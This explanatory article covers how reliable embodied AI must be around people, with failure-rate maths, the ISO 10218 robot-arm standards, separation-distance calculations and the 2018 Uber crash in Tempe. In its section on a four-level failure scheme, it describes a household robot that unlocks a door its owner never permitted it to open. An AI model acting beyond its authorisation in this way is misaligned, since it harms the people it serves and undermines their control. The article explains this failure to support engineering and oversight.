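# How Reliable AI Must Be to Act Safely Among People, in Physical and Connected Virtual Settings

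## What reliability means for a machine that acts among people

Embodied AI is software that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts through a machine. Driverless taxis, delivery robots and robot arms that work beside people in factories are examples, and software agents that switch household devices on and off over a network nearly qualify. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), an account of a panel at an automotive engineering congress, describes it more simply as AI that can do something physical. Every machine fails sometimes, so when one moves among people, its makers and regulators need to know how often it fails, under what conditions, and how badly someone could get hurt.

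In reliability engineering, a discipline much older than modern AI, *reliability* has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. It is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives nearly the same definition, taken from an international standard.

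Whether a machine has failed depends on the conditions stated for it. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. She adds that where nobody has specified or assumed any requirement, nothing can count as a failure. Engineers therefore write down in advance which outcomes and actions are unacceptable, and count only those as *failures*. For a robot that clears restaurant tables, somebody has to decide whether dropping a fork, brushing a diner's sleeve, or stopping to call a waiter counts as a failure. Two companies that decide differently can publish very different failure rates for identical robots.

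The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions under which a reliability claim holds. For example, a car's excellent record in dry Phoenix does not establish that it is reliable in snow. The official term in automated driving is operational design domain, which ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains in its guide to the industry's vocabulary. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the system's geographic limits, the types and conditions of road, the speed limits, the weather and light, and the other road users it would meet, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

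A *fallback* is what a system does when it can no longer continue its task safely, for example because it has left its operating envelope or a part has broken. The aim is to reach a *safe state*, in which the machine poses acceptable risk. According to Standardland's *fallback* entry, in the driving standards either a person takes over the driving or the automated system brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition". A stopped robot arm is normally in a safe state, but a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway may not be.

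### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is what a system can do when things go well, and a single good demonstration can establish it. A video of a robot folding a shirt proves that it can do so, but doesn't show how many attempts the makers filmed. To find out how often the robot succeeds, researchers have to repeat the same task many times. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly criticize benchmarks because average accuracy measures capability and hides how the errors are distributed. For example, a pedestrian detector might be right in 99.9% of camera frames. If the misses are scattered, the car's software can fill in each one from the frames before and after. If they all come in a row while a person in a wheelchair crosses at dusk, the average is the same, but the car may hit that person.

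Safety is distinct from reliability. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss, and argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. Conversely, a robot that never moves is useless but about as safe as a robot can be. Leveson similarly argues that not building a nuclear bomb is the surest protection against an accidental detonation.

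The two goals can also conflict. Strengthening a pressure tank makes ruptures rarer, but the tank then bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. A driverless car faces a more relevant choice between retreating to a safe state and continuing the journey at some added risk. Pulling over at every doubt leaves many trips unfinished, but a car that never pulls over will have a good record only until it meets a danger that requires it to stop.

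Leveson's most telling case is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep, but the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The car deck had no dividers to hold back water. The accident report speculated that if the ship had been moving more slowly in deeper water, people on the car deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them. A sister ship had earlier crossed safely with its doors open. In Leveson's account, the people who designed the ship, planned the harbour and set the timetable had each made sensible decisions based on what they knew.

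No machine that moves near people can be guaranteed to avoid all accidents. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) uses a more workable standard, which requires that physical risk stay within bounds that suit the setting and that the robot recover safely when something disrupts its normal operation. A regulator can test whether a robot meets this standard if someone specifies the bounds.

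### Where the physical and the virtual meet

Almost all of a modern robot's behaviour depends partly on systems outside the robot. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, describes a driverless car as a stack of layers. The hardware at the bottom consists of cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), steering and brakes. The next layers up are the operating system and the messaging software that carries data between components, then the programs that perceive, predict and plan. The top layer is outside the car and consists of the maps, the fleet's pooled data, the remote diagnostics and the servers that send out software updates. The survey's central observation is that a fault seldom stays in the layer where it began.

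Faults travel from software to machines when a command or an update goes wrong. If a faulty update reaches a fleet overnight, every car that installs it has the same defect. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several machines or components fail together because of one shared cause. Faults also travel from sensors to software. A stray reflection can make lidar report something that is not there, and the car then brakes or swerves because its planner is working correctly, but from false data. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker with a laser can produce the same failure on purpose, so the old division between safety (accidents) and security (attacks) blurs when software controls a vehicle.

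Some machines also depend on people at a distance. In *remote assistance*, staff respond to a machine's requests for help without driving it directly. A car blocked by a fallen tree might send camera images to an office, where someone decides whether it may cross the centre line. The practice is common enough that SAE International added terms for remote support when it revised its driving-automation vocabulary in 2021 (*SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, 2021). When a car needs an answer from the office, it can be no more reliable than the mobile network and the person who responds.

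Developers also train and test robots in simulators, where a crash does no physical damage, but a simulator's errors can carry over to the real world. If the virtual tyres grip wet asphalt slightly too well, a car that brakes too late in real rain can pass the virtual tests. The UN regulation of 2026 therefore requires virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria, Autonomous Vehicle International reports.

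An AI system can cause physical harm through a person who follows its advice. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests microwaving the bowl, which is metal. A filter for harmful language would find nothing wrong with that suggestion. Feng and colleagues point out that such filters do not check whether an action respects physical limits, so an innocent instruction can still produce a dangerous movement. A filter would pass the request "Pass me the knife", but whether a robot carries it out safely depends on how fast its arm moves and which end of the knife comes first.

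### Why physical errors are different

Many physical errors are permanent. A robot that injures someone's hand cannot undo the injury the way a programmer restores an earlier version of a file. For this reason, Feng and colleagues treat recovering from a failure as a separate requirement from withstanding disturbances. The difference between physical and digital errors is one of degree, since Bajcsy and Fisac count ruinous investment advice from a chatbot among irreparable harms, and a robot that puts a cup on the wrong shelf can move it. But people usually have some time to intervene before a digital system's error causes damage, and they often have none when a moving machine makes an error.

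A machine acting among people has little time to prevent an accident, and that time can run out before anything has visibly gone wrong. Bajcsy and Fisac describe an autonomous car that approaches stationary traffic at high speed. At 110 km/h, with hard braking on a dry road (a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared), the car needs about 67 metres to stop. If it is 60 metres from the queue and has not yet braked, braking can no longer prevent the collision. The failure happened earlier, when the software did not brake. A safety check that looks only for present harm therefore comes too late, and Bajcsy and Fisac favour filters that predict where a proposed action would lead and change it if a collision or other harm would become unavoidable. Remote staff can rarely help on this timescale. A car in town at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so it travels about 70 metres while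 a helper takes five seconds to look at the screen and answer.

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice or rides in a robotaxi has chosen to use the machine, but a cyclist beside the taxi has not, and she gets little benefit from it. This is more a moral point than a technical one, but it affects how low the failure rate must be, because people commonly tolerate more risk from what they have chosen than from what others impose on them. The UN regulation requires the performance of a competent human driver, which is roughly what the cyclist could already expect of the traffic around her.

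### How small failure rates add up

The simplest mathematical model of reliability assumes that a machine has the same small chance of failing in every short stretch of use. To survive a long period it has to survive all the short stretches in turn, so the chances multiply, and as the stretches shrink the product becomes

R(t) = exp(−λt)

Here R(t) is the probability that the machine has not failed by time t, and λ is the failure rate, or the number of failures per unit of *exposure*. Exposure is the amount of use over which engineers count failures, which may be in hours, miles or tasks. The average time to failure is 1/λ, which people often misread. *Exponential*, a page of NIST's statistics handbook, gives an example with λ = 0.01 per hour. The average time to failure is then 100 hours, but the machine has a 63% chance of failing within those 100 hours.

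The formula assumes a constant failure rate. Hardware typically fails more often when new, because of manufacturing defects, then settles into a long flat period, and fails more often again as it wears out. NIST recommends the formula for the flat period. Software does not wear out, but its failure rate can still jump with an update, with the first snow, or when a company opens service in a new city. An engineer can still use the model by treating each week or month as having its own constant rate, an approximation that the handbook endorses, but cannot carry the rate from one period into the next without checking that nothing has changed.

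The same multiplication applies to a task with many steps. Suppose a kitchen robot needs twenty steps to make a cup of tea and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all twenty about 82% of the time (0.99^20), so nearly one cup in five goes wrong. To complete the whole task 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the same poor lighting spoils either all twenty steps or none, the task succeeds 99% of the time, and if no two steps ever fail in the same run, it succeeds only 80% of the time. Shared causes of failure therefore make a chain of steps more reliable, but they make backups much less useful. Two sensors that each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times will both miss it once in a million if their errors are independent, and once in 1,000 if the same fog blinds both.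 Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities unless there is evidence of independence, and cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together. The tea calculation also leaves out second attempts. A robot that notices a missed grasp can try again, and one independent retry per step raises the task's success rate to 99.8%, but some failures, such as dropping the cup on the floor, can't be retried.

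The number of actions matters as much as the failure rate. A robot that performs 500 actions a day near people, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, averages 0.05 failures a day, or one every 20 days. By the exponential formula, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through any given 20 days without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 such robots would perform five million actions a day and fail 500 times on average. Making each robot ten times more reliable would still leave 50 failures a day, and reducing that to one a day would require a failure rate of one in five million. Machinery standards set numerical targets for *safety functions*, the parts of a machine that serve only to prevent or limit a particular harm, but showing that a machine meets a very low failure rate takes a great deal of testing or use.

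Failure counts are misleading without a measure of how much a machine was used. Pan and colleagues analysed the reports that companies testing driverless cars in California filed between December 2017 and November 2019. The reports covered disengagements, which are occasions when a car left autonomous mode, rather than crashes. Of the four companies in the data, Waymo had the most disengagements, at 224, while Zoox had 58. But Zoox had 0.593 per thousand miles, about seven times Waymo's 0.083. Press reports of robot accidents can show how things go wrong, but they rarely include the amount of use needed to calculate an accident rate.

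### Probability times severity

A failure count treats a chipped plate and a broken wrist alike. *Severity* is how much harm a failure does when it happens, and Pan and colleagues combine it with frequency in a simple estimate:

risk ≈ probability of a failure × average severity of a failure

Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 failures in the robot fleet break a cup, with a severity of 1, and the other breaks somebody's wrist, which the engineers give a severity of 10,000. The average severity is then about 11, and injuries account for about 10 of that. A team that halved the number of broken cups would cut its failure rate almost in half but barely reduce its risk. At 500 failures a day, the fleet would still injure someone about every two days. Pan and colleagues say that this pattern of mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones is common among AI agents.

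Under this formula, engineers can lower the risk by making failures either rarer or less severe. An arm that moves at half the speed carries a quarter of the energy into a collision, even if its software fails just as often. The severity scale is the weak point. Somebody chose the figure of 10,000, which makes one broken wrist count the same as 10,000 broken cups. Averages also hide the worst case, so an engineer who fears a rare catastrophe has to examine it separately.

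### A reliability programme for AI

In their paper, the reliability engineers and statisticians Pan, Hong and Xie set out how to apply reliability engineering to AI systems. They start from the premise that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it has a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. "Our robot is 99.9% reliable" has none of these. A usable claim might be that, in hospital corridors with level floors and normal lighting, the robot made unintended contact with a person fewer than once per 10,000 hours, according to a named set of tests and six months of field records. The definition of failure should cover unacceptable conduct as well as bad results, so a robot that delivers medicine by taking a shortcut through an operating theatre has failed.

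Evidence of reliability comes from testing before release and monitoring afterwards. When the model, data or tools change, the affected parts need fresh tests because the old results may no longer apply. Even real field records need to be read cautiously, as the California data show. Researchers checked those data for *reliability growth*, a fall in the failure rate over time as engineers find and correct faults. Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's seemed to fall by 2%, but its monthly numbers varied about twice as much as the standard model for random counts allows, and after correction the trend was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers advised continuing to monitor Waymo's rate and not reporting progress. Disengagements are also a rough proxy for safety, since they miss every dangerous moment in which nobody took over.

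The paper sorts failures into four levels according to where they come from. In a Level 1 failure, a technical component (a model, sensor pipeline or piece of infrastructure) gives a wrong result, as when a car's detector misses a pedestrian. The main remedies are validation and monitoring for changed conditions.

At level 2, the operational loop fails even though each output looks plausible. The paper describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. The technician follows it and services the equipment incorrectly, though no single part of the system has failed. Checking the document's date would have prevented the error. The same kind of failure occurs when a robot keeps pushing against a jammed door because it has no instruction to stop.

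Level 3 concerns whether the machine's conduct stayed within what its operators had authorised. A household robot that unlocks the front door for a courier has failed if the owner never allowed it to open doors, even if it recognised the courier correctly and opened the door smoothly. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying such a system's duties as carefully as a junior employee's while trusting it as little as an unknown computer account, with permissions it cannot waive for itself.

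Level 4, networks and governance, covers problems in how machines, or parts of machines, depend on each other and in who oversees them. An example would be a warehouse server that sends forty robots down the same aisle. The measurements for this level come from another team's 2024 simulation, which injected errors into a virtual car's object detection and its estimate of its own position. Errors in one module set off errors in others, and statistical models that treated the modules as independent fitted the results worse. A serious accident can involve several levels at once.

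Most of the paper's examples are digital, and some of its remedies do not work as well for physical machines. Rollback, which undoes an action, is among the controls for level 2, but a collision cannot be undone. A moving machine therefore has to rely more on controls that act before harm occurs, such as permissions, speed limits and a dependable stop.

Researchers also disagree about method. Pan and colleagues base their diagnosis on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. Leveson considers this technique unsuitable for safety analysis. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she says that accidents increasingly arise from interactions among components that have all met their requirements, and that nobody can exhaustively test a system with a lot of software. The four levels answer part of her objection, since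 the maintenance assistant is an accident without a broken part, and Pan and colleagues extend the method to cover loops and networks. But analysts can still list only the failures they think of. An analyst going through the *Herald* part by part would probably have listed the bow doors, but the combination of open doors, an undivided car deck, shallow water and a ship at speed is much harder to think of.

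## Factory robot arms that share space with workers

General Motors put the Unimate, the first industrial robot arm, to work in a die-casting factory in the early 1960s. The arm repeated stored movements and could handle parts weighing up to 500 pounds, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an introduction to the current safety standard. Arms of this kind moved the same way whether or not someone was in their path.

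*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes three accidents in which workers got too close to robots. In January 1979 the automated inventory system at a Ford factory in Michigan developed a fault, and Robert Williams, 25, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a fence to repair a robot, accidentally started its arm, and died. Unhooking the fence would have cut the power and stopped the robot, but his colleagues did not know this. In 1984 an American operator who had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back end of the robot, which he apparently thought was harmless, crushed him.

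In Posch's account, no robot arm broke down in any of these accidents, so a more reliable arm would not have saved anyone. A fence with an interlock (a switch that cuts the power when the gate opens) protects people as long as they use the gate. But it also rules out any job in which a worker and a robot handle the same part, such as fitting cables to a panel that the arm holds up.

Engineers therefore developed ways for people to work near a robot without a fence. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, listed four methods in 2011, and a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added details in 2016. In a monitored stop, the arm stands still while a person is in its area. In hand guiding, the worker moves the arm by hand. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm as someone approaches, so that a moving arm never touches anyone. Power and force limiting allows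 contact but keeps the force too low to injure anyone.

### What the 2025 edition changed

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. The new edition absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066 and replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". An application includes the tool, the workpiece and the program as well as the arm, so supplying a safe arm is no longer enough to make a workplace safe. The integrator, the company that installs the robot and its tools, has to assess the whole application.

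The new edition of the standard makes the formula for the separation distance binding. The tables of force and pressure limits remain guidance, but the main text refers to them and requires integrators to measure the forces and pressures of any contact. The new edition also requires an assessment of cyber threats, because an intruder who can reprogram a robot over a network may be able to switch off its protection.

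The 2025 edition is more lenient in one respect, as it allows a higher failure rate for the safety functions of small, slow, weak robots. The old edition generally required the same reliability from the safety functions of every robot. The new one puts a robot in Class I if its arm weighs at most 10 kg, its force is at most 50 newtons and its speed is at most 250 mm per second. All other robots are in Class II.

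Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, says the revision mostly spells out what careful readers of the old text already understood. She led the committee's work on ISO/TS 15066 and works for Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, so she knows the text well but is not neutral. The change seems larger by her own figures, since the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions of a robot and the new one requires more than 20. She concedes that every manufacturer has gaps to fill, and she expects the old edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

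The standard covers only factories and excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that deal with the public. The table-clearing robot in a restaurant therefore isn't covered, even if its arm is identical to one on an assembly line.

### How often a safety function may fail

Machinery engineers grade a safety function by how often it fails dangerously, meaning it would not work if someone needed it. Designers can choose between two overlapping standards, according to *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a chapter for engineering students in Norway. ISO 13849 uses *performance levels*, from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses numbered *safety integrity levels*. IDEC, a manufacturer of safety components, gives the permitted rates of dangerous failure for the performance levels. The last column converts them into years of continuous running.

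| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The 2025 edition requires level d, or safety integrity level 2, for Class II robots, and level b or integrity level 1 for Class I. Dangerous failures should therefore be rare in any one machine, but they add up across an industry. If a company runs 1,000 arms for 4,000 hours a year, each with a safety function that only just meets level d, it should expect about four dangerous failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because someone would also have to be in the way before anyone noticed the fault.

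Few single components are good enough for level d. Take a circuit that fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, or 3.8 times per million hours, which puts it in level b. An engineer can add a second circuit that is able to stop the arm by itself, and automatic tests that detect 90% of dangerous failures in either circuit and stop the arm when they find one. Protection is then lost mainly when one circuit fails in a way that the tests miss and the other fails later. Over a 20-year life, the chance that a given circuit has already failed unnoticed averages about 3% (a tenth of its failures, over ten years on average, at one failure in 30 years). The rate for the pair is therefore roughly

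2 × 0.033 × 3.8 per million hours ≈ 0.25 per million hours

which is comfortably within level d. The share of dangerous failures that the tests detect is called *diagnostic coverage*, and Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists 90% as the bottom of the medium band and 99% as the bottom of the high one.

This estimate leaves out common-cause failures. If one failure in five disabled both circuits at once, as a voltage surge might, that would add about 0.76 failures per million hours and use up nearly all of level d's allowance. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, therefore treats measures against common-cause failures as a separate requirement, along with component reliability, diagnostic coverage and safe software. One of its worked examples is a paper-cutting guillotine that reaches level e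 with two control channels of different design, which are less likely to share a fault than two identical channels.

### Working out the separation distance

In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor such as a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the arm must be able to stop before that person can reach it. In the worst case, the person and the arm are moving straight towards each other, and the minimum separation is the sum of four distances.

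The person keeps walking while the system reacts and while the arm brakes. The arm continues at full speed during the reaction time. It then travels some distance while braking, and if it brakes at a constant rate, its average speed in that phase is half its initial speed. Finally, engineers add an allowance for errors of measurement and for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. The required distance is

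S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + ½v_r t_b + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time, t_b the braking time and C the total of the allowances. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the worst-case walking speed in the standards, and the arm moves at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm brakes in 0.3 seconds, and the allowances come to 0.3 metres. The right-hand column of the table shows the same arm with a camera system that needs an extra 0.3 seconds to recognise a person.

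| Part of the distance | Fast sensor | With 0.3 s of perception delay |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 1.97 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance in both cases, so better brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to walk. The delay adds 0.78 metres, which almost triples the protected floor area if that area is a circle. With the delay and the same brakes, a factory with only 1.19 metres available would have to slow the arm to about 0.27 metres per second or less, roughly a quarter of its original speed.

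The calculated distance is only as reliable as the values used in the formula. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes tests with a UR5, a light industrial arm, that assumed a human speed of 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. With the paper's other values and constant braking, the formula gives a distance of about 0.35 metres. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, it would give about 0.53. The paper also used a reaction time of 0.08 seconds, which covered the controller but not the perception system. That system updated only ten times a second, so a person could move for up to 0.1 seconds before the next update began. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, another laboratory study, includes the sensor's delay as a separate term. Even a correct calculation covers walking but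 not running, because the standard speed is less than 6 km/h.

### When the arm may touch someone

Power and force limiting suits jobs where people and robots work too close together to keep a separation distance. The standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the arm traps a body part against something solid, such as a hand against a table, and the person cannot pull away. In transient contact, the arm strikes a body part that is free to recoil.

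To find a safe speed for transient contact, engineers can treat the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact. The energy of the collision is ½μv², where v is the speed at impact and μ is the effective mass, which depends on the masses of both the robot and the body part. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F has absorbed F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force below a limit F:

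v = F / √(μk)

If, for example, the force limit is 150 newtons, the effective mass 4 kg and the stiffness 25,000 newtons per metre, the arm may move at about 0.47 metres per second. Reducing the effective mass to 1 kg would double that speed, so a lighter arm can work faster under the same limit. If a hand is clamped, the robot has to limit its push and release the person, because an arm that starts slowly can still press hard.

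Whether contact hurts depends on pressure as well as force. A push of 100 newtons spread over a pad of 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, but the same push through an edge of 0.1 square centimetres produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. The 2025 edition therefore limits both force and pressure, and calls for rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft materials.

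The limits are pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body, and Hartmann and colleagues found that the new edition kept the values from ISO/TS 15066. The pressure values come from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a blunt probe against 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Pain normally starts well before injury, which leaves a margin, and researchers can measure it without harming anyone. But these results are a poor guide to safe limits for a frail person, a child or an eye. The new edition requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head.

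### A simple guard over a complex controller

All of these protections can work without anyone understanding the program that plans the arm's movements. The scanner sends its measurement to a small safety controller separate from the computer that runs the robot. If someone comes too close, the safety controller stops the arm, whatever the main computer commands. Lundteigen lists independence from the machine's control system as a feature of such controllers, and European rules require that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once the stop command has been given.

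In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend the same arrangement for AI. They argue that nobody understands the inner workings of trained systems well enough to justify strong confidence in them, and that testing cannot provide it where failures must be very rare. They propose placing simpler systems around the AI as guards, some conventionally engineered to a high standard. The arm's controller could then be a *learned policy*, a program trained on data instead of given a hand-written rule for each situation, and people nearby would not have to rely on it for protection.

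Suppose a badly trained controller swings the arm at a worker once every 100 hours, and the guard, which stops every swing while it works, fails dangerously once in a million hours. When the guard fails, the next swing hits someone and reveals the fault, so accidents happen about once in a million hours. A better controller still helps. If it made such an error only once in 10,000 hours, and a technician inspected the guard every 1,000 hours, most guard failures would be found before anyone got hurt, and accidents would be about twenty times rarer.

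This calculation assumes that the guard and the controller fail independently. If both rely on the same camera, a dirty lens can make the controller steer the arm into a worker and also keep the guard from detecting the worker. The calculation also assumes that the guard can always put the robot in a safe state. A walking robot may not have one, because it can fall on someone when it loses power.

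### Hazards the guard does not measure

Separation monitoring assumes that a moving robot is hazardous and a stationary one is safe, as Clara Vu of Veo Robotics, a company that sold such systems, explained in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*. That is reasonable for an empty gripper, but a stationary arm can hold a hot casting that burns anyone who touches it, or a blade that cuts a worker who turns around too quickly. Force limiting has a similar weakness. A push that is harmless through a padded gripper can drive a screwdriver into a hand, and the sensors in the arm's joints would register the same force.

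A guard at level e would fail in the same way, because the performance level describes how reliably the guard performs its function, not whether that function is the right one. The 2025 edition leaves the choice of function to the risk assessment. It adds a list of hazards from tools and grippers, and integrators must also consider the workpiece. This works when an arm handles the same castings all year, but less well when a robot chooses its own tools and objects, because the integrator can't assess a knife that the robot picks up two years after installation. Such a robot would need permissions that limit what it may pick up, or a guard that recognises what the robot is holding, which usually requires a learned system.

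### What caution costs

A robot arm stops often when its safety system is designed for the worst case. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulation. Its baseline used the conventional formula and treated the person as always approaching at 1.6 metres per second. With the paper's values for reaction time, braking and margins, an arm may move at 1 metre per second when the person is 1.48 metres away, at 0.56 metres per second when the person is 1 metre away, and not at all within 0.49 metres.

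The team replayed recorded human movements for 15,000 seconds, just over four hours. The baseline arm ran at an average of 15% of its intended speed and completed 41 rounds of its task. An arm that predicted the person's movement and could swerve completed 994 rounds, but it strayed far from its planned path, which in a real factory could mean hitting a fixture. The comparison therefore overstates the gain from better prediction alone. A second version could both slow down and swerve, and its average path error was 63% lower.

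*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German integrators, the companies that install robots, in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. This lost performance can itself become a safety problem, because workers who lose time to needless stops have a reason to disable the scanner, much as Urada got around the fence.

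A large protected zone allows the arm to move fast, but people who are only passing by keep triggering stops. Shrinking the zone avoids those interruptions but forces the arm to move slowly or brake harder. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which engineers rarely know when they install the robot.

### Learned perception as part of the guard

Bajrami and colleagues used a camera and a trained pose-recognition program to record where people stood and walked over several shifts at two factories. They then calculated how many stops each permissible zone would have caused. In one robot cell (a robot installation with its safeguards), the recommended protective distance shrank from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. The camera never controlled the robot. A safety engineer reviewed each proposal, and every candidate zone already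 satisfied the separation formula, so a recognition error could slow production but not remove the protection. Two cells are a small sample, and confidentiality agreements kept most of the data private. The researchers could not recruit more companies, partly because changing an approved safety concept requires a new risk assessment.

Parma and colleagues used a camera to help control the robot arm. Software tracked 18 points on the worker's body, and a radar sensor independently checked the worker's position. The controller estimated the worker's acceleration and calculated how close the worker and the arm would come if the arm braked immediately. If it could not find a safe movement, it braked as hard as possible. This method is less cautious than the standard formula because it assumes that the worker's acceleration stays constant while the arm stops, with a margin of 0.25 metres for errors.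 A worker who stumbles towards the arm just after the measurement could use up that margin.

Performance levels are a poor fit for such a system. They were designed mainly around components that break, but a camera system can miss a crouching worker even when every component is working. At 30 images a second, a tracker processes 108,000 images an hour. If it missed a visible person in only one image in a million, it would make an error about every nine hours. Scattered misses matter little, as with a car's pedestrian detector, but a worker in an unfamiliar posture may go undetected for several seconds. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that designers must also use the longest time the software could take, and account for hardware faults, before they can claim a performance level. The paper's framework leaves stopping distance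 out of the formula because it is meant to keep the arm from having to stop. It is useful for making work smoother, but a separate safeguard must still stop the arm when avoidance fails.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards need learned perception. A laser scanner can protect a robot cell without it because the scanner stops the arm for anything that enters, but a guard that lets trolleys through has to distinguish them from people. They suggest combining different kinds of sensor, restricting each learned component to narrow conditions in which engineers can test it more thoroughly, and placing simpler guards around it. In a factory, a camera could adjust the arm's speed when people are at a distance, and a laser scanner could stop it at close range. The scanner would still need its full separation distance, so the camera could prevent many unnecessary stops but could not let a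 fast arm come any closer to people. Parma and colleagues report that sensors with certified human tracking have begun to reach the market since a technical specification for them appeared in 2022. The EU's new machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, adds rules on the safe use of AI.

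## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the human as backup

In a factory cell, a separate safety controller stops the robot arm when the main program makes a mistake. In Uber's self-driving test cars, an employee in the driver's seat had that job. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car recorded no sensor fault, and its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

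The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents. When it crashed, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h).

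### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman; the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | New label: unknown object, predicted to stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | New label: vehicle, predicted to stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Same label, now predicted to drive along the next lane |
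| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The label alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | New label: bicycle, predicted to stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Same label, now predicted to ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | New label: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | New label: bicycle, directly in the car's path; it is too late to steer around it, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
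| about 1 | – | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator starts to steer left |

The car slowed slightly before it hit the woman because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, not because of her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

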